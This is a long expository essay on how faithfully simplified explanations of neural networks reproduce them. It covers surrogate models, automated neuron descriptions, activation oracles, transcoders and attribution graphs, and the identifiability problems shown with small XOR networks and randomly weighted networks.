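The air around Farquharson's models obeyed the same laws as the air around the bridge, regardless of what he believed about it. No such shared laws connect a simplified description to the neural network it describes. Someone chooses a form for the description, such as a straight line or an English sentence, and a program adjusts it until it predicts numbers the network has already produced. Researchers have done this for a network's final outputs, the activations inside it, and the numbers that whole layers pass along.

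### Copying the outputs

To copy a network, a researcher runs it on many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model to those outputs instead of to the correct answers. The copy may be a decision tree, as in Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's work in the 1990s, or a linear formula like the ones Eshbaugh fitted.

The straight-line copy of the insurance network matched it closely, yet predicted people's real costs worse than a line fitted directly to those costs. To see how this can happen, write $y$ for a person's real cost, $f(x)$ for the network's estimate and $g(x)$ for the copy's. Then

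$$y - g(x) = \big(y - f(x)\big) + \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)$$

The fidelity score depends only on the last bracket. The copy's error on real costs also includes the network's own error, which can add to that bracket instead of cancelling it.

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage over a straight line to the bends in its outputs, which a straight copy leaves out. The bends may account for little of the variation in the network's outputs and still account for all of its advantage. This explains why the copy can't beat the best straight line through the real costs, but not why it does worse than that line. The shortfall must come partly from the way Eshbaugh fitted the network and the copy.

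A high fidelity score may not hold for inputs unlike the ones tested. Eshbaugh's house-price network was trained without homes from the bottom tenth by income, and on those homes the copy's fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. A copy can also have low fidelity when the network itself is accurate. Another network learned the curve $x \sin x$ almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, but its straight-line copy scored −0.01, slightly worse than a constant guess.

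Several straight-line formulas can predict a network's outputs better than one. In a network whose units pass on positive sums and block negative ones, each unit is either on or off for a given input. For all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units, the network's output follows a single straight-line formula exactly. The insurance network has 48 such units. For the woman whose estimate was higher than her brother's, a formula derived from the weights gives the network's exact answer, and the same formula works for everyone who shares her pattern.

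The trouble is that hardly anyone may share it. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, note that a trained network can have a nearly separate pattern for each input. They therefore train a second network, with one wide layer, to copy the first. They group the inputs by the second network's patterns, and fit one formula to each group. When the output is a quantity such as a cost, the second network learns by minimising

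$$\alpha\,\big(f_S(x) - f_T(x)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\big(f_S(x) - y\big)^2$$

Here $f_T$ is the first network, $f_S$ is the second, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to copying the first network relative to getting the right answer. The method then fits the formulas for the groups to the labels $y$. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy that is competitive with similar methods, which is a good reason to use the formulas for prediction. This accuracy is weaker evidence that the formulas explain the first network, because the groups come from the second network's patterns, and a network can copy another's outputs without dividing up its inputs in the same way.

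### Describing activations in words

A language model works on text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has an activation for each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the units, or neurons, of another. They did it in three steps:

1. They showed GPT-4 some text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
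2. They gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the neuron's activations on other text.
3. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a$ and the real ones $a$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the numbers vary. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

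A high score means a reader can use the sentence to predict when the neuron will be active on text like the test text. The sentence may still be too broad or too narrow. If a neuron responds only to French cities and the test text mentions no other cities, "cities" and "French cities" get the same score.

Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the network handled the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect on how the network handled the concepts described. A neuron's activity can indicate that a concept is present without affecting how the network handles it, just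 as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

Newer methods describe many activations at once. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model, the oracle, that answers questions in English about the activations of a target network. The researchers run the target on some text and copy its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a question, and a row of placeholders, and feed in one set of rescaled activations at each placeholder. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compares this with steering, in which engineers add numbers to a network's activations to change its behavior. With an oracle, researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own in the same way, leaving the target unchanged.

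The natural score for an oracle is the share of correct answers it gives to questions whose answers the researchers already know. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), oracles have even recovered secret information that researchers had trained into the target. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, because the question alone wouldn't reveal it, but it doesn't show that the target was using the information at the time. When a question has no known answer, researchers also need to tell knowledge from a guess. *Confidence and Calibration* cites findings that a language model's activations can carry a signal of uncertainty that is missing from its written expressions of confidence.

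A natural language autoencoder needs no known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes it as two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The first turns a list of activations $h$ into an English description, and the second turns the description back into a list of numbers $\hat h$. Researchers train the two together to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. With $\bar h$ for the average activations, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

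$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

This has the same form as Eshbaugh's fidelity score, except that it compares activations instead of outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models, and points out that the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. A false description can get a perfect score if the second model turns it back into the right numbers.

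*From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the target was processing, and that further training does not make such claims less common. Training might leave them in because the second model can still use them to predict activations. If the first model writes "a letter from a lawyer" for all formal complaints, the second model can learn which activations go with that phrase, even if no lawyer wrote any of the letters.

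Chalnev tested a similar system, and its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Text can identify an activation without describing it, just as the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat. Simple linear classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories.

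### Swapping layers for sparse features

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the numbers at each token separately, much as the insurance network processes one person's details. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

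Many of the neurons in an MLP respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One suspected reason is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, designed to undo this mixing. It takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to predict the MLP's output. It has many more units, called features, but it is also trained to keep nearly all of them at zero on any one token. Researchers hope that each of the few active features will stand for something people can name. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders trained on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and uses them to study how the smallest version of GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

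Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ for the features that read from it, and $\hat y^\ell$ for the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Then

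$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The $W$'s are weights, and JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it passes a threshold. Training minimises the squared gap between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real output $y^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features.

They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its error in predicting the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5 per cent. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7 per cent.

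Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active, and this can mislead them too. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The feature would be active on 36 + 59 under either reading, but on 37 + 58 only under the first. They found the mistake because addition is simple enough that they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can test a feature that seems to concern harmful requests on every relevant input.

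A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP. It keeps the original model's attention layers and runs without using the original's outputs. For the small language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test was made harder by using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. But each layer's errors also change the next layer's input, so the differences from the original accumulate.

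The error in predicting single layers is therefore an unreliable guide to how the whole replacement will behave. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) scores the two separately. For the whole replacement it uses the share of matching top tokens and also the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the original gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the replacement's. It is zero only if all the probabilities agree. When judged layer by layer, transcoders fell between two stand-ins made from a limited selection of the network's own neurons. When judged by divergence, replacements built from transcoders were clearly worse than every version built from neurons.

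Results for networks that handle images are similarly mixed. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator and made pictures from 512 prompts. The pictures kept their layout, object placement and style, but their textures and small objects changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier did almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer.

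### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

Since a model that matches half the time is a poor guide to the other half, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out how it works. They run the original network on the prompt and record everything. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, and also freeze the divisors that the network uses to keep its numbers in range. At every token and layer, they then add an error term $e$, the gap between the real MLP output and the predicted one:

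$$\hat y + e = \hat y + (y - \hat y) = y$$

The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and would do so however bad the features were. If every feature were stuck at zero, $\hat y$ would be zero, the error term would be the whole of $y$, and the match would still be perfect. A shipbuilder could get the same kind of match by measuring the drag on the real ship and adding the difference to the scale model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues don't present the match as evidence, and they state that it doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

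They make the correction so that later features respond to the numbers the original model produced. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one another and to the output on this prompt. One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them, and a feature's input is the sum of the contributions that reach it. For example, when the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters.

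The graph also includes error terms, but nothing leads into them, so it doesn't show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much depends on these errors with a replacement score, which is roughly the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back through features to the words of the prompt. On a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the score was 0.61, against 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The score is more informative than the exact match, because a transcoder with useless features would score badly. When a prompt requested malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly everything at the scrambled words was error, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

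Freezing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku outputs "B", for 1945. The graph traces this output to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer. It doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct, because attention performed that step and the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

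### Disturbing the network to check the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original network. In one test, Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that works out the last digit and others that work out the rough size of the answer. The researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, so that each took the opposite of its normal value. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. They advise against reading much into which wrong digit appeared. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 produced 91, while 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

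Ameisen and colleagues also switched off each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Unlike the exact match, this is evidence, because the measured effects could have come out differently. But some of the agreement is nearly certain, because with attention frozen, the method computes the direct effect of one feature on the next from the same fixed weights. The more important test is whether the effects further along the chain also appear. In their case studies, they usually changed several features together and chose the layer at which the change had the most effect. They often had to push features well below zero, instead of switching them off, to get a clear result, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

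The hardest check compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same disturbance in both and compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Over more layers the agreement got much worse, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders predict the original's outputs better than smaller ones but reproduced its mechanism less faithfully, doing slightly worse on the direction of the changes and clearly worse on their size.

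### Why training can favour the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. Olah calls the results preliminary, but the example doesn't depend on any doubtful measurement. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using one unit for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on the network normally learns the same units. Olah then made one input, a list of three 1s followed by zeros, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature, absent from the network, that detects this one list and produces the whole answer to it.

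The penalty on active features favours memorising the repeated list, because memorising it takes only one active feature, while handling it properly takes three, one for each 1.

The outputs are right for the memorised list but differ from the network's when someone changes the list. Suppose, for illustration, that the memorised feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and puts the result in the first three places. For 1, 1, 1 it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first input drops to 0.9, the feature gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, while the network gives 0.9, 1, 1. Asking a what-if question of Woodward's kind therefore reveals the fault. Olah tried building such questions into the training by penalising responses to small changes that differed from the network's. In the toy case this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He doubts that matching these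 responses perfectly would be desirable in a real network, where some of them are side effects of spreading concepts over many neurons.

Olah also gives a reason to trust transcoders more than models that reproduce only a network's final output. A transcoder has to reproduce the result of each layer. Two sorting programs can put a list in order by different methods, but if one has to match the contents of the other's memory after every step, they are probably using the same method.

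Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues recognized. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gives a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but it is misleading if the intermediate steps contributed to the model's computation.

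*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that reproduced a network's outputs without reproducing the steps that led to them. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it determines whether the first two of its four yes-or-no inputs differ and the last two also differ. The first layer compares each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer detects whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and four of these detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes. The transcoder's graph therefore shows a single step, although the network computes the answer in two.

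The cause is again the penalty, which rises a lot when another feature activates but very little when an active feature writes to one more layer. If the same thing happens in real language models, cross-layer transcoders should attribute too much of the computation to early layers. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders did not show this pattern. In Google's Gemma 2, the cross-layer version attributed nearly all of the output to the first two layers. The researchers call this indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

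A reader of the post objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values between yes and no. The reply was that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, like multiplying by repeated addition and by the method taught in schools. The reader is right about forecasting outputs, but the lookup table wrongly predicts what happens if someone removes the second-layer neuron, even on the 16 familiar inputs.

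### Scale models and simplified descriptions

A shipbuilder has a reason to trust a towing test before comparing it with any full-size ship. If the list of relevant quantities is right and the ratios match, the pi theorem guarantees that the ratio measured in the test also holds for the full-size ship, even one that nobody has built yet. Trust in a simplified description of a neural network depends instead on how well it has matched the network it was fitted to. That record supports predictions for inputs like those already tried. No theorem determines which inputs are alike in the right way, and Eshbaugh discovered only by testing that the copy failed on the lowest tenth of incomes.

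The towing test also includes a correction for friction, which is a little like the error terms in a local replacement model, but a shipbuilder can use Froude's friction figures for a ship that hasn't been built, because they came from flat boards. An error term comes from the network's own activations on a particular prompt, so it doesn't help predict the output on another prompt.

A scale model and its target also share causes. In the wind tunnel, real air separates from a real edge, and if the ratios match, the same forces act in the same proportions as on the bridge. Engineers could therefore use the section model to study flutter before anyone had a satisfactory theory of it. A straight-line copy of a network shares only its outputs. A description in words shares even less, since its predictions come from another language model that reads it. Transcoders come closer to the scale model,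 because they have to match the network at every layer and the replacement model keeps the original's attention layers. But the transcoders replace the parts that people want explained, and they are trained to be accurate and sparse, whether or not their steps match the original's.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than bridges. Farquharson could not cut holes in the girders of the real bridge to see what would happen, so he needed a model that would respond as the bridge would. A researcher with access to a network's weights can switch off any unit, run the network again, and restore the unit afterwards. The researcher can therefore use a simplified description, such as the attribution graphs, to choose which unit to switch off and predict the effect, then test the prediction on the network itself instead of on a stand-in. Outsiders who study a closed commercial model can't do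 this. They have to experiment on a substitute, as the bridge engineers did, but they have no matched ratios for judging when the results carry over.

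## Why several explanations can predict a network equally well

A researcher who can run a neural network on any input and change any part of it may still find several explanations that fit all her results but contradict one another. A network with six hidden units can have tens of thousands of rival explanations, compared with only a handful for the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

Suppose every customer in a shop buys one apple and one pear, and the receipts show only the total, £1.50. The apple may cost £1 and the pear 50p, or the other way round, and a thousand more receipts of the same kind won't show which. Statisticians say the two prices are not identifiable from these receipts. A receipt for two apples would make them identifiable, because halving its total gives the price of an apple, and subtracting that from £1.50 gives the price of a pear.

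Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a formula. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs on a given input or what it would output with a certain unit switched off. She also chooses which explanations to admit and how to measure their errors. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

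$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(f),\; S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(f)$ is the correct answer to question $q$ about the network $f$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ is the size of the error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the admissible candidates has the lowest average error.

Eshbaugh's fidelity score fits this pattern. The questions are about the network's outputs, the candidates are straight-line formulas, and the error is the squared difference between the formula's output and the network's. Usually only one straight line fits best, so the explanation is identifiable, but it can still be a bad one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of ties between candidates, underspecification and overdetermination, which need different remedies.

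### When two inputs always agree

Suppose that a network has two yes-or-no inputs, $a$ and $b$, and that they are equal in all the available data. The network outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. "It copies $a$" predicts the output correctly 100 per cent of the time, and so does "it copies $b$". Two other simple rules do just as well:

| Explanation | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 |
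|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A million more examples with $a=b$ would not exclude any of these rules. A single test with $a=1$ and $b=0$ excludes two of them, including either "it copies $a$" or "it copies $b$". A second test with $a=0$ and $b=1$ leaves only one rule.

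If the researcher also allows linear formulas, infinitely many explanations fit the data. The formula $w_a a + w_b b$ matches the data perfectly whenever the weights add up to 1, as with 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. For $a=1$ and $b=0$, these three formulas predict outputs of 1, 0.5 and 3.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too limited to choose among the explanations the researcher allows. It mainly affects methods that judge an explanation by how well it predicts outputs or activations. For example, the neuron descriptions "cities" and "French cities" made equally good predictions because the test text mentioned only French cities.

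In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in trained networks. They trained small two-layer language models on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks appeared to do this by computing how deeply each bracket was nested and then attending to the most recent one at the right depth.

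The researchers simplified this last step by compressing the numbers that determine the attention pattern into as few as four dimensions. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified version matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Their analysis suggests that the simplified version kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for the new patterns.

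Another simplification, which made the network put all its attention on a single bracket, was misleading in the opposite direction. It matched the original well even on new patterns. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the network.

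Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character of programs written in Java. When they simplified one attention component at a time, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was words that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in real code show which bracket comes next.

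The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Later work has found similar failures with newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 papers as evidence that explanations based on circuits (Li and colleagues) and sparse features (Heindrich and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues) often fail to generalise.

### When two units carry the same answer

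In overdetermination, the network contains more than one mechanism that could produce the behaviour on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, $X$, that is either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of the hidden units is 1, so it always equals $X$.

A researcher looks for the circuit responsible by keeping some units, setting the others to zero and checking the output:

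- With only $A$, the output is always right.
- With only $B$, the output is always right.
- With both, the output is always right.
- With neither, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1.

Three different circuits therefore get a perfect score. If the researcher instead removes one unit at a time, she may make the opposite mistake and conclude that neither unit matters, although the network fails when both are removed. Removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ still carries the answer, and vice versa. In language models, other components can similarly compensate for one that researchers have removed, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect.

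Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation, because the circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ are the same size. Swapping the two units would leave the network unchanged, so any choice between these circuits is arbitrary. The preference also excludes the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description of the network.

No new input can distinguish the circuits either, because both units copy every input. The researcher has to put the network into a state that no input produces, for example by setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0. The network then outputs 1. The circuit with only $B$ leaves $A$ out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 excludes the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

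Adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer every question perfectly. But in this example the researcher knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, where a backup pathway may be active only on certain inputs, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

To find out how many explanations fit a trained network, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which means it determines whether its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. They explained the network in terms of logic gates, such as AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR, which gives 1 if at least one is.

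They first looked for circuits by trying every way of removing units and connections and running what was left as its own network. In 85 cases, the remaining network still computed XOR perfectly.

For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates. A single unit can often be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, producing 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible pairs. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The interpretations of different units have to fit together, which excludes many combinations. The circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

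The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. They then changed those steps and tested whether the algorithm and the network responded alike. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's units.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer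 parts to spare, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

The raw number of circuits probably exaggerates how much the explanations disagree. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, just as $A$, $B$, and $A$ and $B$ together count as three. But the two algorithms for XOR are different procedures, and interpreting a unit as an OR gate is different from interpreting it as an AND gate.

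Large language models may have less of this problem, because they use their parts for far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last three layers of connections, where every layer has at most three units, they found 3,209 circuits that worked. The whole network must have at least as many, because each of these circuits still works with the earlier layers left intact.

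### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was related to the task. A scan covers many places, and testing each one separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold means that about one in twenty will pass by chance. Bennett's team wanted to show why such analyses need to correct for the number of tests.

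*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers set all of BERT's weights at random, so it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words in each sentence. They then tested whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and did not expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

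They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. The probe distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance, and the number of tests does not explain this result. The likely reason is that a random network still gives different activations for different words. If "awful" always produces one set of random numbers and "wonderful" another, the probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review, even though BERT has learned nothing about film reviews.

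In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate method, the sparse autoencoder. Like a transcoder, it has many features and keeps most of them at zero, but it is trained to reproduce its input activations instead of predicting an MLP's output. They trained these autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

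For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each feature from text on which it was active. The language model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

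As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model new random numbers for every token, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because of the words themselves, which even random layers keep distinct from one another.

The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. In random networks, a typical feature was active on only one token or a few, while in trained networks the features of later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. A description such as "active on the word 'the'" may be true of a feature in a random network, but a high average score for such descriptions is not evidence that the network has learned something complex. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks, and they mention earlier work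 on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

These results are weaker evidence about identifiability than the XOR counts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the BERT demonstration to two other faults: chance findings and a mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they might claim. A probe measures whether information is present in the activations, so someone who reports that the network computes the information is claiming more than the probe measured.

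### What the remedies rule out

An obvious remedy is to repeat every analysis on random networks. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network beats all 100 random ones, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, $p$ can't go below about 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each:

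- Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the tone of film reviews much better than guessing. None of the layers did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than on random networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained model's initial representations of words, from which a probe could already explain about 45 per cent of the variation. After the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better.

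The comparison rules out the possibility that a score comes only from the input text and the network's general design. A network that fails the test may still have learned what the probe is meant to detect, as BERT probably has with the tone of reviews, but the probe's score isn't evidence that it has. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, or compare it with a half-trained copy, to study more narrowly where or when it acquired the information.

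However, we can't use the comparison with a random network to choose between rival explanations of something the network has learned. A random network would be unlikely to copy either $a$ or $b$, so "the network copies $a$" and "the network copies $b$" would both pass easily.

Another remedy is to admit fewer explanations. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself from almost any activations, so researchers limit its capacity. This rules out explanations that fit only because they are flexible. In the table of four rules, admitting only rules with a single input eliminates two, but "it copies $a$" and "it copies $b$" remain, and they are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that preferring simple or sparse explanations still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than its rival. A preference for simplicity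 can even select the wrong explanation, as it did when Olah's transcoder memorised a list because that took fewer features.

Testing on new kinds of input rules out any explanation whose predictions there differ from the network's outputs. It is the best remedy for underspecification, and two tests settle the case of $a$ and $b$. But an explanation can match the network on one kind of new input and fail on another. For example, the simplification that put all the attention on one bracket matched the network on new patterns and failed only on deeper nesting. New inputs don't help with overdetermination, which requires interventions.

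Interventions may not rule out competing explanations if each explanation is tested only on the units it mentions. All 159 matches in the XOR network passed a test of this kind. In the network with $A$ and $B$, the circuit with only $B$ would also pass if nobody ever changed $A$. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest that an explanation should also have to justify what it leaves out. Whether an explanation passes also depends on how flexibly researchers may match an algorithm to a network. Sutter and colleagues have proved that existing matching methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

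### Explanations at different levels

Some philosophers would deny that having several explanations is a problem, because people explain complicated things in different ways for different purposes. For example, a researcher can say that the network that learned clock arithmetic adds numbers and discards multiples of twelve, and also that it combines waves. Both statements are true, since the first describes the network's task and the second describes how it performs that task.

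Méloux and colleagues accept this kind of pluralism, but designed their experiments to exclude it by counting only explanations that had the same purpose and used the same kind of simplification. One can check whether two explanations conflict by looking for a hypothetical case in which they predict different results. "It copies $a$" and "it copies $b$" conflict because they predict different outputs when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. "It does clock arithmetic" and "it combines waves" do not conflict, because the first doesn't cover what would happen if somebody damaged one of the waves.

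Some of the 85 circuits may conflict less than they seem to. "$A$ is enough to produce the output" and "$B$ is enough to produce the output" are both true. They conflict only if a researcher presents one unit as the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the candidate explanations when the evidence can't distinguish between them, which in this case means saying that either pathway is enough.

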